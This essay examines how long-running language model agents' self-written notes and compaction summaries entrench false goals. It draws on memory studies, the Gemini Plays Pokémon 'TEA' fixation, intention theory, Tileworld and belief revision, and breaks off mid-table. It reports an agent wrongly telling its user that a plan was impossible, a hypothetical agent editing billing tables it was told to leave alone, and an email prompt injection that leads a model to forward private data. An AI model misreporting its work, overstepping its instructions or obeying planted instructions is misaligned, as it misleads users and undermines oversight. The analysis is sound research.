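# How self-written memory entrenches false goals in long-running language model agents

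## Agents that keep their own notes

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal a user gave it. Coding assistants work this way, as do agents that handle customer requests or run experiments. Some agents work on one task for hours or return to the same project for weeks. To do that, they write notes on their progress, their goals, and lessons from earlier mistakes, then read them later, when they can no longer access much of what they originally saw. If a mistaken goal gets into the notes, the agent can keep pursuing it long after the evidence suggests it is wrong.

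### Why a model needs notes

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, which ordinary use doesn't change. Anything it knows about its current job has to come from its context, the text it can read at one moment, which has a maximum length. The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists these two limits among the main reasons for giving models a memory. Long jobs easily exceed the maximum length. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical run on two long programming benchmarks at several hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), more than many models can hold. A longer context only partly helps, because response quality degrades as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives this as a reason to keep the context small.

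So developers give the agent a memory store, text that sits outside the context until the agent reads some of it back in. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input $x_t$, uses the reading function $R$ to retrieve relevant content from its memory $M_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$ based on these and its current goals $g_t$. The second line updates the memory with the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they stay fixed, so anything the agent learns while running must be stored in $M$. Each note influences the next action, which in turn influences the next note, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the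 memory for many steps.

This notation separates goals from memory, but an agent that maintains its own goal list reads $g_t$ from $M_t$.

### Once round the cycle

In a hypothetical example, a company assigns an agent the goal of making its nightly sales report finish before 6 a.m. The agent runs the import that feeds the report and sees it stall, with errors from a supplier's data service. It looks for an explanation, finds a plausible one in the project chat, and saves a line about it to a notes file.

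Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes how Claude models can create, edit and delete files in a folder by issuing commands that the customer's own software carries out. It also gives the instruction that Anthropic adds to every such session, which tells the model to look in the folder before doing anything else, to record its progress there, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment.

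Engineers use compaction to keep an agent's context from filling up. According to Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation, once the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary of the conversation so far, and the system drops everything that came before the summary. The practice is common among coding agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all summarise when they reach a token threshold.

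The agent's only record of its past is now the summary, the notes files and whatever its work has left on disk. It reads them and acts again. When Salle and colleagues forced compaction at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models went through this cycle 15 to 28 times per task on average.

### What memory gains an agent

Du gives the example of an agent that works on a large codebase through the week. Without such memory, on Monday it would retry the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spanning several sessions, where replacing active memory with a long context alone cut completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that stored experience lets an agent adapt to a particular user or codebase without retraining.

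Customers report large gains too. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, and the document-checking company Wisedocs credits it with 30% faster verification. These are testimonials in a vendor's announcement, with no description of the comparison, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it is believable that memory helped. People who run agents for weeks are unlikely to give up notes, so the practical question is what kind to keep.

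### What goes into the store

The most faithful record an agent can keep is its raw trajectory, which *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ordered sequence of its observations and actions, $\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle$. The trajectory is also the longest record, so agents rarely work from it directly and rely on a running summary instead.

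Goal lists serve a sound purpose, which is to keep an agent on its assigned task. For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features before any real work starts, and that every later session begin by reading them. Luo and colleagues describe explicit, persistent goals as a remedy for agents that drift from their task through a series of locally sensible steps. But a goal can persist in the list even if it is wrong. The list contains the recorded goal, which is the agent's own account of what it is trying to achieve, and this can differ from the assigned goal.

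Agents also store inferred lessons, or abstractions. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent may store "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" and discard the record of the three occasions. Luo and colleagues' definition requires a set of rules $\mathcal{K}$ drawn from a batch of trajectories to be far shorter than the batch itself, $|\mathcal{K}| \ll \sum |\tau|$. A lesson also applies more widely than a summary, since the agent will use it on tasks that none of the original trajectories covered.

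Real products mix these. When a session starts, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads instructions that the user wrote and notes that the model wrote for itself. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that the model treats both as context and that neither binds it. It also says that an instruction given only in conversation can disappear at compaction, while the main project file is reloaded from disk. A wrong entry in a file can therefore outlast a correction made in conversation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps a folder that a person can open, containing summaries, durable entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence, according to the company's *Memories* page. But OpenAI describes the output of its server-side compaction as encrypted and not meant for human interpretation, so an operator who suspects that a false goal has got in can't simply read it to check.

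### Writing, retrieving, consolidating, deleting

Operations on a memory store include writing, which adds or edits an entry, and retrieval, which brings an entry back into the context. The retrieval rules determine which entries can influence the agent. Claude Code, for instance, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file at the start of every session, and opens the more detailed files only when the model looks for them. The model therefore reads every entry in the loaded part of the index each session, whatever the entry's quality.

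In consolidation, a model rewrites trajectories or older notes into something shorter and better organised. Anthropic sells this as a feature called Dreams. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then produces a new store that merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. The old store stays unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one, but this safeguard works only if someone makes the comparison.

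*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) describes the risk as losing details, temporal order or conditions that later tasks need. Sometimes the cause is an ordinary coding error. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of its consolidation code rebuilt each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including the count of how much support the guideline had.

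Deletion gets the least attention. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found that the literature focuses much more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering or relinquishing it. Product documentation also offers little advice on deletion. Anthropic suggests periodically deleting memory files that the agent hasn't accessed for a long time. This clears out unused files, but it can't remove a false goal at the top of a list that the agent reads every morning.

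### What one summary discards

Back to the sales report. Suppose the agent's explanation for the stalled import came from this message, which an engineer posted in the project chat on 3 March:

> Might be the trial account? I think they cap those at about a hundred requests a minute.

The context fills, and the agent's summary contains these two lines:

> Supplier's service is limited to 100 requests per minute. Next step: build a queue that spreads the import over the night.

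The summary omits the date and the source, which was an engineer's chat message rather than the supplier's own terms. It also drops the doubt in "might" and "I think", and the condition that the cap applied to trial accounts. Most readers would still call it competent. On 10 March the company moves to a paid account with no cap. The queue now only slows the import, which pushes the report past 6 a.m. The recorded goal now works against the assigned one, and nothing in the two lines gives the agent a reason to suspect it.

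The usual instructions for writing summaries do little to prevent this. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks the model for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The UK's AI Security Institute asks for the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps in the default prompt for Inspect, its tool for evaluating models. A model could include its sources and doubts under either prompt, but neither mentions them specifically.

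Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, observes that developers tune agents' memory systems for token count, speed and retrieval quality, all of which reward dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, attributions and dates. Casual remarks need these qualifiers most but are also the most likely to lose them. In a labelled collection of memory entries that Kwon cites, 55% of those drawn from conversational hearsay had lost the claim's original standing, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email.

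The loss gets worse over time. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial memory products on constructed conversations that mentioned early on that an employee was an administrator. Her access later changed in a session that the products were not given. In all four test sessions, both products kept her promotion to administrator as a flat fact, with nothing to mark it as old.

Agents' summaries also lose rules. One programming benchmark used by Salle and colleagues opens with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing from the agent's first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times more often than instructions about what to build.

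Yet forcing compaction earlier made no measurable difference to task performance for the two models with million-token windows whose runs compacted often enough to tell. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, in which the objective never changes and the agent can reread its progress on disk. That seems right, and it means that good results on these benchmarks are weak evidence about goals that do change, because an agent can finish a fixed task with notes that would be useless if the task stopped making sense.

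### Reading a note without its history

Imagine that the supplier's published terms really had set a permanent cap of 100 requests a minute for every customer. The agent's two-line summary could have come out word for word the same. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the general problem compactly. Write $C(H)$ for the summary of a history $H$. Then there are cases where

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2,$$

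and a model that has only the summary cannot tell which history produced it. In the example the two histories call for opposite behaviour. A permanent cap justifies the queue, while a guess about trial accounts calls for a quick test before anyone builds anything. When the agent wrote the note it could tell these apart, because the chat message was still in its context. When it reads the note it can't, and a more capable model would be no better off with those two lines alone.

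Even a careful writer can leave out something important, because they have to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter. On 3 March, the type of account looked like a minor detail. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) includes this constraint in its formal model, where the agent commits to a summary before the later question arrives. Each further compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can lose more information but can't recover what is already gone.

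The reader's one way to catch an error is to go back to the evidence by searching the chat, rerunning the test or asking the supplier, but it needs some reason to look. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that when most of a summary is correct, the model proceeds as though it had everything and doesn't return to the files and documents behind it. Keeping the full record doesn't seem to solve this. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but performance was no better than with a plain summary. One model's score at reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

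*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) provides the closest look at an agent in this position. It describes an ordinary coding session in which an agent worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted and decided to do it, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The decision had appeared only in the model's private reasoning, which the summariser did not receive.

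Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before that moment, 35 times with each of three compaction methods and 15 times with compaction switched off. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction. With a method they designed, which preserves every user message and all of the agent's visible prose word for word, it kept to the plan about twice as often as with the ordinary summary or a third method that trims the record by fixed rules. This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki were testing their own method, although a second model showed the same advantage.

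They interpret this to mean that after compaction an agent has to infer what it intended from whatever traces remain, as an outside observer would. Here the agent lost a sound plan because the history was missing. Missing history can just as easily make an agent keep a bad plan. An agent that reads "build a queue", but can't see that the reason was a trial account, has no reason to stop building when the company starts paying.

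## False goals and when a goal should be dropped

It makes sense to call a goal false when something it presupposes is not true. In the sales report example, the agent wrote itself the instruction "Build a queue". An instruction is neither true nor false, unlike a claim that a supplier caps requests, but this one depended on a fact about the company's account. That fact stopped being true on 10 March, when the company moved to a paid account. Most goals depend on facts in this way.

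### What a goal presupposes

A useful list of these presuppositions came out of a different question, which was when an agent may give a goal up. In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, proposed principles for how an agent should balance its beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. They meant these as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They describe an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when it can drop that goal. Their central definition is of a persistent goal:

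$$\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\;\wedge\;\text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\;\wedge\;\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\;\neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the agent and $p$ is what it wants to bring about. LATER $p$ means that $p$ is false now but will be true at some point, and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. So the agent wants $p$, believes $p$ is false now, and won't stop wanting it before it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

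A second version ties the goal to a reason, $q$. The agent may then also drop the goal once it believes $q$ no longer holds. In the sales report example, $p$ is a working queue and $q$ is roughly "a queue helps the report finish before 6 a.m."

Each of these exits corresponds to something the agent was taking for granted. Turning them round gives a definition. A recorded goal $g$ is false, relative to the assigned goal $a$, if at least one of these is the case:

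1. $g$ is impossible.
2. $g$ is already met.
3. Achieving $g$ no longer serves $a$.

In symbols, with $\Diamond g$ for "$g$ can still come about":

$$\text{False}(g \mid a) \iff \neg\Diamond g \;\vee\; g \;\vee\; \neg\text{Serves}(g,a)$$

Cohen and Levesque's rule tells an agent to drop goals it believes to be impossible, finished or pointless, whereas the definition of a false goal depends on what is true. An agent can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still pursue a false goal for as long as its beliefs are wrong. After compaction, many of an agent's beliefs about its task come from its notes, so the rule is about as reliable as the notes.

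A recorded goal fails the third condition only when achieving it would contribute nothing to the assigned goal or would set it back. A clumsy queue that gets the report out at 5:50 still serves the assigned goal, even if a better queue would get it out at 3 a.m. If every second-best plan counted as a false goal, the term would cover most of what any agent does.

Goals failed in this way long before language model agents existed. Wray and Laird (2011), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, give an example from TacAir-Soar, a system of simulated fighter pilots. A pilot that may use deadly force counts the aircraft nearby, then chooses a defensive attack if enemy planes outnumber friendly ones and an offensive attack otherwise. The count takes some reasoning and remembering to work out, so the pilot stores the result. Suppose the pilot has begun a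 defensive attack when one enemy plane flees, leaving the sides equal. The stored count doesn't change, so the pilot continues the attack, which is still possible and unfinished but no longer has a reason behind it. Wray and Laird call such behaviour irrational, meaning inconsistent with what the agent itself knows, because the pilot has all the knowledge it needs to pick the right tactic but applies it to an outdated count.

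### How firmly to hold a goal

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, worked out what follows from different rules for dropping goals. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the agent's possible courses of action. Something is "optional" if it holds on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it holds on all of them. An agent that intends $\phi$ can then have one of three kinds of commitment:

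| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved $\phi$ | $\text{BEL}(\phi)$ |
| Single-minded | it believes that, or no longer believes $\phi$ is an option | $\text{BEL}(\phi)\vee\neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\phi)$ |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved $\phi$, or $\phi$ is no longer among its goals | $\text{BEL}(\phi)\vee\neg\text{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\phi)$ |

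Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so they can prove that the agent will eventually believe this. If the goal is impossible, that belief is false, and the agent drops the goal by wrongly recording it as done.

Under single-minded commitment, an agent drops a goal when it notices that the goal is impossible, but keeps a goal that is still possible and no longer serves a purpose. A single-minded agent would keep building the queue after 10 March because the queue can still be built. Open-minded commitment can handle this case too, as long as the agent's goals change when the reasons for them do.

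Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change its goal, but once it has chosen a way to reach that goal, it won't reconsider the method. This strategy, which they find particularly interesting, also describes well how an agent that works from notes gets trapped, even though it sounds sensible. The agent would give up the nightly report at once if the company cancelled it, but until then it would keep the queue.

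The two theories also differ in how much doubt an agent needs before it drops a goal, and this matters in practice. Cohen and Levesque's agent gives up on an unachieved goal only when it believes the goal will never come about. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent gives up once it stops believing the goal is possible, so serious doubt is enough. Consider someone searching a house for a key that isn't there. Each empty drawer makes the key less likely to be in the house, but no single drawer proves its absence. Under the first rule, the search could go on until every drawer had been checked, which could take a very long time in a large house. Under the second, it stops when the searcher loses confidence that the key can be found. An agent can follow the second rule only if its notes keep some record of how confident it was at the start, and summaries tend to leave this out.

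Rao and Georgeff's results about success also depend on assumptions that compaction breaks. To show that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has achieved its goal, they assume that it acts only on its intentions and keeps its beliefs about the goal from one action to the next. They consider this reasonable in a world free of surprises, where the agent does not forget what it believed. To show that the agent actually achieves the goal, they also assume that it is "competent", meaning that its beliefs are true. They acknowledge that real agents often can't meet this condition.

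The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the classic argument against reconsidering intentions all the time. He pointed out that people and machines have limited time to think, and that an intention is useful because it settles something. Someone who has decided what to cook can stop weighing other dinners, start on the shopping, and make further plans around that dinner. If they reopened the decision every few minutes, they would lose most of that benefit.

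Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list three roles of intentions in this kind of theory. An intention gives the agent the problem of how to carry it out, filters out conflicting intentions, and inclines the agent to try again when an attempt fails. These roles are helpful when the goal is sound, but they also keep a false goal going. The agent puts its effort into finding new routes to the false goal, rules out the alternative that ought to replace it, and takes failure as a reason to try another way.

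### Gemini Plays Pokémon

The best-known case of an agent caught like this comes from Pokémon Blue, a video game in which the player explores a map and trains creatures for battle. In March 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play it. Google's technical report on that now superseded model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the setup and what went wrong.

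The assigned goal, to beat the game, was in the system prompt, which the model reads at every turn. The program listed the agent's actions in the model's context. Every 100 turns the model replaced the list with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries again. The model also maintained a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with entries for contingency plans, exploration and the like. Every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini read the same context, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

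*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) restates this arrangement in a notation that shows what the model reads at each step. At turn 3,450, for example, the model would see its last 50 actions unsummarized, summaries of a hundred turns each for the period before that, and only summaries of summaries for the oldest part of the game. The program filled in a map of explored places using data from the game's memory, but the model wrote the goals and summaries.

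In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini had evidently learned about the remakes in training, and several times it became convinced that it needed the TEA. It spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

By the definition above, "find the TEA" is a false goal of the first kind, since the game makes it impossible. The goal directly above it, getting past the guard, was sound because it was achievable and unmet, and it served the assigned goal. The agent only needed to look for a different item. But no observation in the game would have shown that the TEA did not exist. Like the person with the key, the agent could only keep failing to find it, and there was always somewhere else to look.

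Google calls the general problem "context poisoning". False information about the game state gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and summaries, and can take a very long time to undo. The agent then fixates on impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, it reasoned that a guard blocking the entrance might move if the agent walked into a house and out again. Google notes that a person would immediately see that this made no sense, and that the agent could keep repeating the same mistaken statement.

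Poisoned contexts also led to what Google calls the "black-out" strategy. When all the player's creatures faint, the game moves the player to the nearest healing centre and takes half their money. The agent would cause this on purpose instead of trying to leave a place on foot. This case is less clear-cut than the TEA, because blacking out does get the player out, though at a high price. Whether the goal counts as false depends on whether walking would have worked. It may also be harder to correct than the TEA search, because looking for an item that isn't there at least produces repeated failures, while blacking out on purpose works each time and leaves the agent with a record of success.

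The critic should have caught these mistakes, since it reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns, four times for every summary. Google reports that the critic was one of the causes of the fixations. This isn't very surprising, because it read the same goals and summaries as the agent. Any error in them reached both. The critic was also the same model, with the same imperfect recall of the remakes, so it had no independent information to correct the assumption that a guard would want TEA.

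For the second run, which began in May 2025, the prompt told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where creatures appear. Google judges that this worked at least partially, since the agent avoided several hallucinations drawn from other games. The prompt may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge at a few critical places. The second run took 406.5 hours against 813 for the first, but this is weak evidence about the prompt's effect, because Zhang had been changing the program throughout the first run, and the second used the finished version and a newer release of the model. The prompt also addressed the source of the false belief and not the notes, so it would not help an agent that picked up a false belief elsewhere, such as from a remark in a project chat.

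*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, a commentary on the report, singles out the goal list as the cause, arguing that the model became fixated once a hallucination had entered the list. Google attributes the problem to the goals, the summaries and the critic, and closely relates it to the agent's tendency to repeat actions from its long history instead of making new plans when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. That tendency could produce some of the same behaviour without a false note. Google describes this observation as anecdotal, and its account of context poisoning also comes from watching the game, with no count of the episodes and no comparison with a run without the goal list. The case shows that an agent can pursue a false goal for many hours while the assigned goal is in plain view, but it doesn't show which part of the system caused the false goal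 to persist.

The agent couldn't have finished the game without persistence, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain its search for TEA. After losing to one opponent, Gemini spent over 24 hours training two weaker creatures for the rematch, and won. At another point, a quirk in how the program sent button presses left it stuck on a slope for four hours, and it tried one approach after another until it thought of using a flying move to get out. Google rightly praises this ability to stick to a goal over long stretches. It would be hard to tell the training from the search for TEA by the hours spent alone.

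### What constant reconsideration costs

Researchers had measured the value of sticking to a plan long before this, in a simulation called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. The world keeps changing while the agent thinks.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much it knew and how reliably its actions worked.

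Martha Pollack, one of Tileworld's creators, then replicated and extended the work on a larger scale in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan. More committed agents generally scored higher, but beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference.

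The advantage was clearest at middling rates of change. Pollack compared the most and least committed agents with a *t* statistic, which measures the gap between two averages against the variation in the scores:

| Rate of change | *t* | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | P < .15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | P < .0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | P < .0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | P < .0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | P < .0005 |
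| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | P < .25 |

In slow worlds both agents had time to deal with whatever came up, so the committed one gained little by thinking less. As the worlds sped up, time spent thinking did more harm and commitment became an advantage. In very fast worlds, missed opportunities began to matter more, and at the fastest rate both agents failed at nearly everything. The committed agent's average was at least as high as the other's at every rate Pollack tested.

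This is good evidence against questioning goals at every step, but much weaker evidence for never questioning them. Commitment in these experiments mostly meant passing over new options that conflicted with the current plan, which is different from keeping a plan despite evidence against it. Even the most committed agent reconsidered its options when it finished its plan, which happens quickly in Tileworld. A search for an item that doesn't exist never finishes, so an agent that waits until its plan is complete would never reconsider the search, even though this is when it most needs to.

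Gemini had a review every 25 turns, a reasonable compromise between boldness and caution, and still spent hours on the TEA. Tileworld can help decide how often an agent should reconsider, but it has little bearing on what the agent should read when it does, because its experiments include nothing like a context in which several notes repeat the same mistake.

### Drift, planted notes and forgotten instructions

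Several other failures of long-running agents look much like false goals from the outside but need different remedies.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Experiments on it belong with the evidence on how models treat their own earlier statements. The sales report agent would be drifting if it slowly neglected the 6 a.m. deadline and started tidying up the company's code. An agent with a false goal may not have drifted. Gemini, for example, was still trying to beat the game when it went looking for TEA. Rereading a goal list is the usual remedy for drift, but it makes things worse if one of the listed goals is false.

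Sometimes an outsider deliberately plants the bad entry in the agent's notes. One version of this is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read as it works. In Google's tests, the attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to forward private information, and the attack works if the model follows them when the user asks for a summary. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, and it resisted them better than earlier versions had. This training teaches a model not to follow instructions from the wrong source, so it offers little protection against a false goal that the agent wrote in its own notes by mistake. A planted goal that gets into the notes can persist in the same way as a mistaken one.

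Forgetting an instruction is close to the opposite problem. For example, a user tells an agent not to touch the billing tables, a summary leaves this out, and the agent edits them. Research on rules lost in summaries suggests that this is common. The notes needn't contain anything false, and the operator can restore the missing instruction by loading it again. Reloading instructions doesn't remove a false goal, however. Gemini's assigned goal was in its context on every turn, but "beat the game" doesn't rule out a search for TEA if the model believes that the TEA is needed.

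One agent can have several of these faults at once. In the sales report example, the queue continued after the reason for it had ended because the summary left out the condition, but the forgetting and the false goal are still separate faults. If the operator restores the missing condition on 20 March, the agent may already have two weeks of other notes written on the assumption that the queue is still needed.

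### How a goal could gain support without new evidence

Those two weeks of notes suggest something worse than a mistake that merely survives. A false goal might become *harder* to remove as time passes, even if the agent learns nothing that supports it. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent reads its notes without the reasons and doubts that originally went with them.
2. Language models favour their own earlier statements.
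3. When a note guides an agent's actions, those actions produce records that agree with the note.
4. The agent makes new notes from those records.

If all four hold, the notes from the last step become input to the first, and the agent also reads these without their history. More entries then support the goal.

The sales report agent shows how this might happen. It takes the cap in its summary as fact and builds the queue, which keeps the import from exceeding 100 requests a minute. The errors stop. They would have stopped after 10 March anyway, but the agent never finds this out because it never sends a faster burst. Its log shows an import running without errors under the limit, and when the agent consolidates the log, it writes a lesson to keep this supplier's imports below 100 requests a minute. Someone who doubted the original line would find a summary, a log and a lesson all consistent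 with it, but all three trace back to a single chat message.

A little arithmetic shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the agent starts out undecided about the cap, at odds of 1 to 1, and that the engineer's remark is twice as likely if the cap is real as if it isn't. The remark should raise the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Now suppose that the agent later finds four entries that all descend from the remark, and treats each one as a separate piece of evidence of the same strength. With $r$ for the strength of each piece and $n$ for the number of entries, the odds come out as

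$$O_n = O_0 \times r^{\,n} = 1 \times 2^4 = 16,$$

or about 94%. The correct answer is still 67%, because copies of a remark add nothing to it. Language models don't do this sum explicitly, and whether they behave as though they did is something for experiments to settle. But an agent without a record of where its notes came from has no way of knowing that it should count the four entries as one.

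Some of the premises are better supported than others. The first is well supported by the studies of summaries and compaction, although losing the reasons isn't always harmful. When Peleg Pelc and colleagues removed a simple agent's past reasoning from its history and left only its tool calls and their results, the agent did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on coding tasks. The fourth premise is close to a description of what consolidation does.

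The second premise is an empirical claim about models, and it may depend on how a product presents its notes. According to Peleg Pelc and colleagues, the coding agent OpenCode puts the summary into the context as the model's own reply to a question about what it has done so far. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, puts it in a message from the user. If models favour their own statements, the same false line could influence the model more in OpenCode than in OpenClaw.

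The third premise is the most doubtful. Acting on a false note often produces evidence against it, as when an agent tries a door it had noted as unlocked and finds it locked. The argument therefore works only if the agent's actions avoid the test that would expose the mistake, as happens with the queue, or if the agent records the failure in a way that leaves the goal in place. An agent that writes "No TEA in this town, try the next one" accurately reports a failed search but still assumes the TEA exists. Whether the problem is common or rare depends on how often real agents write notes like that.

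Suppose it is common, and on 20 March the operator adds a note saying the account has no cap. The agent now has two entries that can't both be right, so it must drop one. It would be reasonable to keep the one with more support. The operator's note is a single line, while a summary, a log and a lesson all support the supposed cap.

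## Entrenchment orderings in the theory of belief revision

When two notes can't both be right, an agent needs a way to decide which to give up. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this decision since the 1980s under the name belief revision. They developed the theory for ideal reasoners and databases, and a language model need not follow its rules. But the theory defines "entrenched" exactly, so we can check whether an agent's notes preserve beliefs in a rational pattern.

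### Three ways to change a belief set

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their 1985 paper, *On the logic of theory change*, set out general rules for removing a claim from a body of beliefs and for adding one that conflicts with it.

AGM represents what an agent believes as a belief set $K$, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. With $\text{Cn}$ for "all the logical consequences of", this means $K = \text{Cn}(K)$. An agent can change $K$ in three ways:

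- Expansion, $K+p$, adds the sentence $p$ and removes nothing, even if the result is contradictory.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$, along with enough other beliefs that $p$ no longer follows from what is left.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Revision is a combination of the other two. To accept $p$, the agent first gives up the belief that $p$ is false, then adds $p$:

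$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

An agent told that the supplier has no cap would first stop believing that there is one, then add the belief that there is none. The first step, contraction, is the difficult one because other beliefs may imply the cap, and the agent would have to give up some of those too.

AGM doesn't prescribe one method for doing this. It lays down postulates, which are conditions that any rational method should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic ones for revision:

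| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = \text{Cn}(K*p)$ | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | The agent adds only $p$ and what follows from $p$ and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If $p$ conflicts with nothing, the agent simply adds it |
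| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K*p = K*q$ | Only the content of $p$ matters, not the wording |

Two supplementary postulates together require that, when $q$ is compatible with $K*p$, revising by the conjunction "$p$ and $q$" has the same result as revising by $p$ and then adding $q$.

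Contraction has its own versions of closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality, a further pair for conjunctions, and one postulate without a counterpart, called recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Recovery, the most disputed postulate, requires that an agent that gives up $p$ and later regains it also regains every belief it lost in giving up $p$. In one counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. When a reliable source later reports that she did have a child, recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, which would be unreasonable.

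### Why the agent needs a ranking

Writers on AGM often describe its guiding idea as minimal change, meaning that an agent should give up no more than it has to. This idea usually doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Rott proves in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that when new information contradicts old beliefs, the beliefs changed by one consistent way of accepting it are never a proper subset of those changed by another. For example, an agent that keeps A and drops B has made different changes from one that keeps B and drops A, and neither has changed less in this sense. The AGM postulates don't determine the choice either, since an agent can satisfy them all and still respond to every contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences.

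So the agent needs a preference among its beliefs. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed an ordering they called epistemic entrenchment. Here $p \le q$ means that $p$ is at most as entrenched as $q$, and $p < q$ means that $p$ is less entrenched. On Rott's account, one belief is more entrenched than another if the agent is more reluctant to retract it. If the agent learns that $p$ and $q$ aren't both true, and gives up $p$ while keeping $q$, then $q$ was more entrenched.

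Gärdenfors and Makinson's ordering has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
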